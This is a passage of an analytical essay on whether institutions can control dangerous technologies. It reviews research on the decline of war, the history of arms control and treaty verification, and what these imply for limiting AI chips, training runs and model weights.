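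The planet has no outside enemy to provide that last push. In *The God Test* (2026), Wright suggests that AI could take the enemy's place. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI policy (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he argued that no country can protect itself alone from an engineered pathogen or a hacking program that spreads across borders. Each would need to know that others were not developing certain kinds of AI, which he expects to be harder to check than nuclear weapons. He doubts that formal inspections will be enough, and wants countries to be on good enough terms to learn what the others are doing through their ordinary dealings. His remedy is largely psychological. He wants people to get better at seeing an adversary's point of view, partly through meditation. In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor regretted that Wright proposed so little policy.

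A reviewer in The New Republic objected that natural selection does not push life towards complexity, since worms and bacteria are still everywhere. This barely weakens the claim about human societies, which could become more complex for other reasons. The reviewer's other objection, that eighty years under the threat of nuclear war have made people "neither wiser nor more cooperative", is harder to answer. It goes too far, since a shared danger gives states a reason to cooperate, and the nuclear powers did sign arms-control treaties. But a shared danger doesn't give states a way to trust each other, and the same powers also built tens of thousands of warheads.

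Wright also concedes that technology can make a relationship less cooperative. If two superpowers both believe that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the world, the one slightly behind has a strong incentive to attack before it loses.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney bases a related theory on violence instead of trade. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people can live safely without a common government only while they have limited power to hurt each other. Once they can destroy each other quickly, security requires some form of government over the whole area within reach. Weapons that can reach any country therefore require government on a world scale. His model is closer to the early United States, whose member states bound themselves and one another with shared rules while keeping much of their power. He rejects a world empire, which would be dangerous in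 its own way.

This theory describes what safety requires, but states can fail to provide it. The European powers went to war in 1914, when they could mobilise millions of men by railway and had no government above them.

### Why it might wear them out

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter was less hopeful. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules, and that each addition tends to cost more and achieve less than the one before. Plunder paid for much of the early Roman Empire's expansion. When conquest was no longer profitable, emperors raised taxes and kept reducing the silver in their coins, until many subjects found that the empire's benefits were not worth what it cost them.

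Institutional capacity is a form of complexity, so Tainter's argument applies to the advice to build more of it. He also thought that rival states can be trapped into bearing the burden of complexity, because none can safely simplify while its neighbours keep arming. The theory is weak on timing. Tainter accepted that a new source of energy can delay collapse, as coal and oil did, which makes it hard to tell a society near its limit from one with centuries left.

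The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon had a similar worry about ideas. *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000) opens with an airliner that lost its hydraulic controls over Iowa in 1989. The crew worked out how to steer with the engine throttles, and more than half of the people on board survived the crash landing. Homer-Dixon thinks whole societies are increasingly in that crew's position. Their problems get more complicated and arrive faster, so they need more practical ideas, but the supply does not automatically keep up. Ideas for better institutions are often the hardest to put into practice because powerful groups block reforms that go against their interests. His argument is very similar to the race between two rates, and it also lacks units. Nobody can count the ideas a society needs, so a shortage is much easier to identify after a disaster than before one.

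### Are complex weapons harder to copy?

Complexity could also give institutions more time by slowing the spread of weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) compared two attempts to copy the leading weapon of the day. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to build battleships that could match Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has spent much longer trying to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter, and Gilli and Gilli judged that it had not succeeded, despite extensive spying. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A small flaw in one component can ruin the performance of the others. Stolen blueprints omit much of what is needed to avoid such flaws, because that knowledge exists only in the experience of engineers and their firms.

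The argument also applies to some software, such as an F-22's flight code, which is of little use without the aircraft. But anyone who copies an AI model's weights has a working system without having to learn how the developer trained it. Complexity protects chip manufacturing from imitation far better than it protects AI models. The machines that make advanced chips are at least as hard to imitate as a stealth fighter, but if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that publicly available models trail the frontier by only a few months, lack of know-how has not delayed imitators of AI models for long.

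### The case that war has declined

None of these theories predicts how much war there should be, but if complexity has been bringing people together for long enough, the effect should be visible in the historical record.

The best-known case that conflict has fallen is the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* (Pinker, 2013) gives the main figures. During the Second World War, interstate and civil wars killed almost 300 of every 100,000 people in the world per year. The rate was almost 30 during the Korean War, in the low teens during the Vietnam War, in single digits in the 1970s and 1980s, and below 1 in the early twenty-first century. As of 2013, no great powers had fought each other since 1953.

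Pinker attributes the decline in violence to inventions rather than to an improvement in human nature. These include governments that punish aggression, democracy, international organisations and commerce, which makes buying things more worthwhile than stealing them. Most of these are institutions, so if he is right, the frame's claim about causes is well supported.

Commerce is the item on his list closest to Wright's theory, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-ran an earlier study of how economic dependence affects armed disputes between states, but looked at full-scale wars instead and found no clear effect. Because wars between states are so rare, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But trade alone has certainly not been enough to prevent war, since Russia invaded Ukraine while selling gas to most of Europe.

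A few disasters also dominate Pinker's averages. GiveWell (2015) calculated that the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao killed about 50 people per 100,000 a year, averaged over the twentieth century, which is comparable to the worst national murder rates today. A single event on that scale could cancel out decades of progress.

### Could the long peace be luck?

Scholars call the period since 1945 the "long peace". The computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked in 2018 whether it could have happened by chance. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, explains the method. He used the standard dataset, Correlates of War, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and their battle deaths. His starting point was a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist and pacifist. In Richardson's model, wars begin at random at a constant average rate,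 and their sizes follow a power law,

Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α),

where x is the number of battle deaths. Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 deaths. At that value, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times rarer. He illustrates how strange this is by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now. Some 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass very long runs of tiny ones, and could easily conclude that there were no giants.

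To test whether the long peace could be due to chance, Clauset created many artificial histories in which the distribution of war sizes did not change after 1945. In each, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical list. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter of wars. There were ten large wars between 1914 and 1939 and only five between 1940 and 2003, but a stretch at least as quiet as 1940 to 2003 appeared in 62% of the artificial histories. On the same assumptions, there is a 43% chance in any century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

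Clauset then extended the model into the future and estimated in his 2018 paper that the postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it passed the usual test of statistical significance. He told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought whom, and why, might shorten that time.

This shows that the long peace could be luck, but falls well short of showing that it is. Large wars began about every 6 years from 1823 to 1939 and about every 13 years after that. Halving the rate of large wars would be a major achievement, but with so few wars to count, the test can't distinguish it from chance. Clauset accepts that the small sample is part of the reason, and says his results rule out only a dramatic change.

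*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 soldiers and civilians. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years, so sixty years without one is not unusual.

They also argued that past wars understate how deadly war is on average, because the worst possible war is much larger than any that has happened. They fitted a curve to the largest conflicts, capped it at the world's population, and calculated the average it implied. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, that average was 37 million deaths, about twice the average in the historical record.

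Cirillo and Taleb describe their results as "at variance" with claims of a long peace, but they also write, more fairly, that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change. The 93-year figure is based on two thousand years of history, and for most of that time the world's population was much smaller. When they scaled every conflict to today's population, the average gap fell to 35 years. If conflicts of that size occurred at random at that rate, about 18% of sixty-year periods would still pass without one, so luck remains a possible explanation, though a less plausible one than the 93-year figure suggests.

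The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached the bleakest conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019), though he told 80,000 Hours that he had wanted Pinker to be right. He tested three meanings of "decline of war" on about two centuries of data. Only the rate at which states start conflicts had declined, and only at the end of the Cold War. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) gives his estimates of how far a war might escalate. Once a war has killed 1,000 people in battle, it has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War. If there are 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that at least one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. This is lower than Clauset's 43% partly because the threshold is higher, at 70 million deaths or more instead of under 17 million.

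Pinker replied in National Geographic that Braumoeller treats every use of force as equally likely to escalate, when firing cruise missiles into Sudan in 1998 was far less likely to do so than invading Iraq in 2003. A review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo accepted Braumoeller's finding that conflict initiation has not declined steadily since 1816. But it called his case that war sizes have stayed the same "weak and confused", because he had only failed to detect a difference between the periods before and after the Second World War.

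### Wars missing from the data

Clauset and Braumoeller both relied on Correlates of War, which for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries counts a war as interstate only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, point out that its list of interstate wars therefore contains none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when Europeans were conquering much of both. The list also leaves out the American, Russian and Chinese civil wars, and in practice it begins after the Napoleonic Wars. These omissions make the past look more peaceful than it was, which hides any later decline.

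In Project Mars, a newer dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, wars began much less often after 1950. The evidence for a decline is still strong when only the larger wars are counted, and it is stronger when deaths are measured against world population. Deaths fell partly because better military medicine saved wounded people who would once have died. But the data leave out most deaths from disease and hunger, which used to kill more soldiers than the enemy did in many wars, so the true decline could be larger.

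Other methods give a similar date. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an analysis that dated a change in the pattern of battle deaths to 1950. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found that wars had not become more severe despite rapid population growth. Spagat and colleagues report his estimate of at least a 66% probability that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947, which makes a decline more likely than not but does not firmly establish it.

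Spagat and colleagues think the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 explains the date of the change. Each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed, with terrible loss of life, and the war came close to going nuclear. American, Soviet and Chinese leaders learned to keep later wars limited. Such a sudden change doesn't fit well with theories about complexity, since supply chains and specialisation had been growing for generations. Deudney's theory fits best, because the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and two rival powers could now threaten each other with ruin. But the two powers relied on deterrence, alliances and some restraint rather than the common government he thinks safety requires.

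### The count in 2025

All these datasets end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), which has figures going back to 1946, counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most on record. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. They included fighting between Iran and Israel and between India and Pakistan. Thirteen conflicts each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992.

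Deaths have also risen. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) counted about 75,600 in 2019, the lowest figure since the Syrian civil war began. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) reported about 244,600 in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024. One-sided violence against civilians accounts for all of the latest increase, as deaths from other organised violence fell slightly. It killed 14,200 people in 2024, according to *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), and 76,500 in 2025. The rise was mainly due to massacres in Sudan after a paramilitary force captured El Fasher.

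Excluding massacres and fighting between non-state groups, conflicts involving states killed about 154,000 people, or just under 2 for every 100,000 people in the world. Pinker's figure of less than 1 is therefore out of date, though the rate remains far below that of the Vietnam era. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025 alone, well above Clauset's threshold for a large war.

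### Which measure matters for AI?

The number of conflicts is at a record high, the average person is much less likely to die in one than in 1950, and the risk of another world war may not have changed. All three can be true because each describes a different aspect of conflict. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts any conflict involving a state that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, so a border clash that kills 25 people adds as much to the total as the war in Ukraine.

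War deaths per head can fall simply because the population grows. The world has about 3.6 times as many people as in 1945, so a war that killed as many people as the Second World War would now kill less than a third as large a share of humanity. Clauset objects that dividing by population treats everyone on Earth as equally involved in every war, as if doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He is right if the aim is to understand what produces wars, but deaths per head is the better measure of how safe an ordinary person is.

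For AI, the risk of the worst war matters most, because a society can learn from a disaster only if it survives. The historical record is least informative about this risk. Large wars are rare, most of those in the datasets happened before nuclear weapons existed, and a war that killed everyone would leave no one to study it. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a modern war could reach everyone, unlike a war in ancient Italy, which could not have affected anyone in Australia.

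Still, Clauset's result is compatible with the frame. Between 1823 and 2003, armies went from muskets to hydrogen bombs. If the sizes of wars followed the same pattern throughout, something must have offset the enormous growth in destructive power, which is all the frame's historical claim requires. But deterrence or luck could have offset it as easily as institutions.

Braumoeller found some evidence that institutions reduce conflict. Groups of states that share an international order, such as the Western countries after 1945, have mostly stayed at peace with one another. But he also found that these orders make war with rival orders more likely. If the same is true of AI, the coalition of democracies that Anthropic favours could bring its members closer together while raising the risk of war with China.

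## When have states managed to control dangerous technologies?

States have tried to control battleships, nuclear bombs, biological weapons, poison gas and encryption software, with very mixed results. These attempts are a more direct test of whether states can manage dangerous technologies than the history of war, which can't show whether institutions, deterrence or luck kept the peace. Each arms control agreement covered a particular technology and left evidence of who complied.

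Whether an arms control agreement succeeds depends partly on what governments wanted from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability, and advantage over a rival. Governments usually pursue several at once, so an agreement can leave thousands of weapons in place and still satisfy every government that signed it.

| Attempt | What states agreed | Years after the technology appeared | Means of checking | Who broke or left it |
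|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Limits on the largest warships of five navies | 16, from Britain's *Dreadnought* | Spies and newspapers | Japan left in the 1930s |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing | 1 | Inspectors, had states agreed | Nobody |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No new nuclear states; existing ones to pursue disarmament | 23 | Inspections of civilian nuclear sites | Iraq and Libya cheated; North Korea left |
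| US-Soviet and US-Russian limits, from 1972 | Limits on long-range missiles, and later on warheads | 15, from the first intercontinental missile | Satellites, and later inspections | Russia suspended the last treaty in 2023 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A complete ban | More than 50, from German sabotage in the First World War | None | The Soviet Union and Iraq |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A complete ban | 78, from the gas attack at Ypres | Inspections, including of private factories | Syria, and Russia according to Western governments |
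| US encryption controls, 1990s | Mainly American export rules | About 15, from the invention of public-key encryption | Licences and prosecutions | Programmers and users in many countries |

### Ships that nobody could hide

The naval treaty worked for a while because cheating was slow and hard to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so a rival's spies had plenty of time to find it. In 1932 the British Admiralty judged inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Spies could miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but a little extra weight hardly affected the balance of power.

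The Washington treaty and a later one signed in London held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when Japan and Germany turned against such limits. The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. The treaties saved them money on battleships for over a decade, but didn't prevent the Second World War or stop competition in aircraft, which would soon make battleships much less important.

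### From the Baruch Plan to nine nuclear states

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative at the United Nations talks on atomic energy, called for an authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. Its inspectors would have wide access, and no great power could veto punishment for countries that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

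The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and negotiate controls afterwards, which would have left the Americans with no way to check what anyone else was doing. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to accept inspectors and stop their own programme while the Americans were still armed. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

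In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2026 there were nine, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. South Africa, the only other country to have built any, dismantled its six bombs around 1990.

Kennedy's estimate of how far nuclear weapons might spread was partly a way to win support for test ban negotiations, since he was describing what might happen if they failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still deserves some of the credit for limiting that spread. More than 180 states without nuclear weapons have joined, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. American protection also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs, and American pressure stopped secret work in Taiwan and South Korea. In their Knight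 First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan note that enforcing nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They argue that it has been feasible only because bomb material is scarce.

The treaty's inspectors have also missed violations. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA inspected its declared sites. The agency later gained broader powers, but only in countries that accepted them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

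### Fewer warheads, and a habit of not using them

The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, so better relations probably did as much to produce arms control treaties as the treaties did to improve relations. The total is still falling because the United States and Russia keep dismantling retired warheads. But the number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, and SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert.

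A norm against using nuclear weapons developed alongside these agreements. In 1955 President Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. Later presidents treated them as different from other weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that this restraint lasted because "no nuclear weapons" is a line everyone can recognise, whereas a rule allowing only small ones would have no natural stopping point. Each war fought without them also made their use seem more abnormal.

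This norm is hard to separate from fear of retaliation. The best evidence for the norm is that nuclear states have accepted stalemate or defeat by countries without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. But fear may have played a part in Vietnam, since North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies. Leaders may also have seen little military value in using nuclear weapons against guerrillas.

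### What is left in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had already stopped taking part in its transparency arrangements in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia offered to keep the main limits in place, but the United States wanted a better deal that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake agreement not to do anything drastic for six months, with little sign of what would follow.

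China has less reason to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at just over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, declared that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

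The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its members can't agree on how to strengthen it. Their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a joint statement. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes this largely to a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a habit of letting one regional dispute decide the outcome. The problem may be broader, since Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful nuclear technology.

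These failures don't mean that more states are about to acquire nuclear weapons. Delegates still expressed general support for the treaty, and it had survived two earlier failed conferences. But the limits on the two largest arsenals depended on relations between two governments, and ended when those relations got bad enough.

### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire kind of weapon but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the West learned how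 large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

Negotiators spent the 1990s trying to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, so that its members could check each other's compliance. The United States rejected their draft in 2001. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, research on defences against germs, and export controls.

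The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks. Its inspectors visit military sites and private chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes. This is probably the greatest success of arms control, since it removed whole arsenals that governments had spent decades building. It helped that generals had come to see gas as an awkward weapon, because wind could easily blow it back and it was much less effective against soldiers with masks.

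The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every member from using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The convention's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Western governments also blame Russia for poisoning a former spy in England with a nerve agent in 2018. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

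Punishing violations is also difficult. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile states won't give up weapons they consider essential to their aims, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep the arms control process going. The Soviet biological programme supports the first claim, but the second is only partly fair. Washington publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, but it lacked proof and had no inspectors to send. In Syria there was plenty of evidence, but Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect its ally.

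### Encryption got away

The attempt to restrict strong encryption failed more completely than any of these bans. The US government classed it as a munition, so companies generally needed a licence to export it. For much of the 1990s, the easiest way to get a licence was to weaken the product to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and by 1997 a graduate student with a network of ordinary university computers could find the right one in under four hours. The government also proposed a telephone chip that would let officials with a warrant listen in. A researcher found a way around that feature in 1994, and hardly anyone bought the chip.

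Programmers showed that export rules could do little to stop information from spreading. The U.S. government spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann after his encryption program PGP spread abroad, then dropped the case in 1996. Supporters published the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers. Other protesters printed the code for an encryption method on T-shirts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The government largely abandoned the controls around 2000, after court rulings against them and pressure from American software companies.

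The restrictions delayed strong encryption in ordinary commercial products, which probably helped intelligence agencies for a few years. They also left a security flaw in many websites. In 2015, researchers found that these sites still accepted the old weakened keys, and that attackers could trick a visitor's browser into using them.

### Inspectors can see too much

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in, so distrust alone isn't enough to explain this. But a visit that confirms a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. A workable deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

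They set this out as a model in which one state might arm in secret while another watches. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, their condition for a deal that deters secret cheating is roughly

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the deal's total benefit to the two sides, and so the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat is after a successful build-up than if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

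Suppose S is 10, G is 20 and k is 0.5. If a weapon is slow to build and each attempt to cheat has a 10% chance of success, the rival needs only about a 6% chance of detecting each attempt. If the chance of success is 40%, the rival needs a 58% chance of detection. These numbers are invented, but they show why spies were enough to detect cheating on battleships but wouldn't be for a weapon that a state could finish in weeks.

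To raise τ, a state usually has to let in inspectors, which can create the second problem. Iraq is the clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden his weapons. That office also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but he had good reason to fear for his life.

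During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could watch from space. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Negotiators solved part of the problem with a sensor at a factory gate, which could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

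Even with good technology, politicians must decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

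Coe and Vaynman's theory explains these cases well, but it understates how hard it often is to deal with cheating. Their model assumes that a state which detects cheating will respond, and that both sides know what they stand to gain or lose. They conclude that the two sides would always reach a deal if transparency did not conflict with security. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that rivals must first be willing to bargain. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can create that willingness. The theory is therefore better at explaining which weapons states limit than when they decide to negotiate.

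### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have tried to identify in advance which technologies states can control. According to Daley, they compare technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and by how deeply each technology is built into armies and the wider economy. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they might find more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply built in.

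| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian use** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after about 1970 | Possible with light inspection or none, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell** | Possible with close inspection, as with nuclear material | Worst prospects, as with cyber weapons |

Nuclear inspections work fairly well because power stations are separate from most of what a country wants to hide. An inspector who measures uranium at a power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Biotechnology is much harder to inspect because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and a factory that uses one may have commercial secrets that an inspection could expose.

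Both problems arose with anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers tried to ban them in the late 1970s, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans had no good way to prove it harmless. Inspecting satellites closely enough to verify a ban would have exposed their most sensitive military equipment.

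Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies. In recent decades, five of these have been widely used and had military and civilian versions that were hard to tell apart. Biotechnology is the only one of the five with a major ban, and that ban has no inspections. This fits their theory well, but with so few cases, the result depends heavily on how they classified each one. A technology's category can also change. Space rockets and military missiles looked alike in the early 1960s. Later, missiles moved into underground silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads, so states could tell them apart by satellite. Engineers may therefore be able to make some technologies easier to control.

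### Chips, training runs and weights

AI chips are the most promising part of AI to control, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and a large data centre needs so much power and cooling that satellites can find it. Counting chips in declared data centres is a bit like counting battleships in port, except that a battleship's purpose was obvious. The same cluster of chips may serve an online shop in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon without looking any different.

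Verifying a limit on AI training requires some information about what the chips are doing. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain amount of computation before starting it. To check compliance, a monitor might need records of how many chips were running, how they were connected and what work they did. Those records could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading company trains its models.

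Daley proposes monitoring that reveals whether a state has complied and as little else as possible, and that lets the state check what was collected. It would resemble the INF Treaty's factory sensor. Chips might use cryptography to certify how much training they had done without exposing the model or its data. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of protected information in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that a full system could withstand a hostile government. Better AI would also help that government infer secrets from apparently harmless records. The inspected state might then allow less access, which would give its rival more doubt about compliance and more reason to demand intrusive inspections.

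The problem is worse for AI because a model, unlike a battleship, can be copied quickly. A state that catches a rival after an illegal training run has finished may find that the model is already on several other computers. Cheaper training also weakens these limits, as it does the EU's threshold, and some models can now improve their answers by using more computation after training. Daley therefore sees training runs as useful for early warning, but not as a permanent measure of danger.

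Model weights are much harder to control. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. The same file can help a student learn chemistry or a terrorist build a weapon, so inspecting it may not show what its owner intends. Inspection is also riskier than it is for missiles, because anyone with full access to the weights can copy them.

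While a model's weights are secret, their owners can guard the few places that hold them. Once somebody publishes them, controlling them is much like controlling encryption in the 1990s. Large models need more expensive computers than an encryption program did, which may give governments some time. But a government that waits until after publication will probably be no more successful than the officials who investigated Zimmermann.

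Vaynman and Volpe think states may do better to limit behaviour when they can't verify limits on a technology. Two governments could agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, for example, without opening any data centres to inspection. The norm against nuclear use is the best precedent. But states can enforce such a promise only after somebody breaks it, which is too late if the first violation is catastrophic.

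A state that expects to win decisively has even less reason to accept limits. Daley doubts that a country confident of gaining a lasting monopoly on advanced AI would join a monitoring system that reduced its advantage. This was part of the problem with the Baruch Plan, since neither side would accept a sequence of steps that left its rival ahead. Better inspection technology can't solve that problem unless both governments become less sure of winning or more afraid of the race.

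### The close calls of 1962 and 1983

Most of the successful agreements came at least 15 years after the technology they controlled, and the complete ban on chemical weapons took 78 years. The world was exposed to the danger in the meantime, and with nuclear weapons it came uncomfortably close to disaster.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from extreme heat. According to one officer aboard, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

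On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning. That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

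Nielsen's account oversimplifies in suggesting that either man single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. Even if B-59 had destroyed an American ship, Kennedy and Khrushchev might have stopped the fighting there. But neither country had planned to rely on the judgment of an exhausted submarine crew or one sceptical officer. After the Cuban crisis, the two governments set up a direct hotline. This was an early confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that lets rivals communicate and lowers the risk of miscalculation.

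### Why survival is weak evidence of safety

Surviving these crises doesn't show that the danger was small. If a crisis had killed everyone, no one would be left to study it, so anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, even if the danger was large.

Imagine 200 planets with nuclear weapons. On 100 of them, the chance of a war that kills everyone is 0.1% a year. On the other 100, it is 2%. After eighty years, people will still be alive on about 92 of the safer planets and 20 of the more dangerous ones. Historians on all 112 will find the same record of eighty years without such a war, and those on the 20 dangerous planets will have no special reason to suspect that they were lucky.

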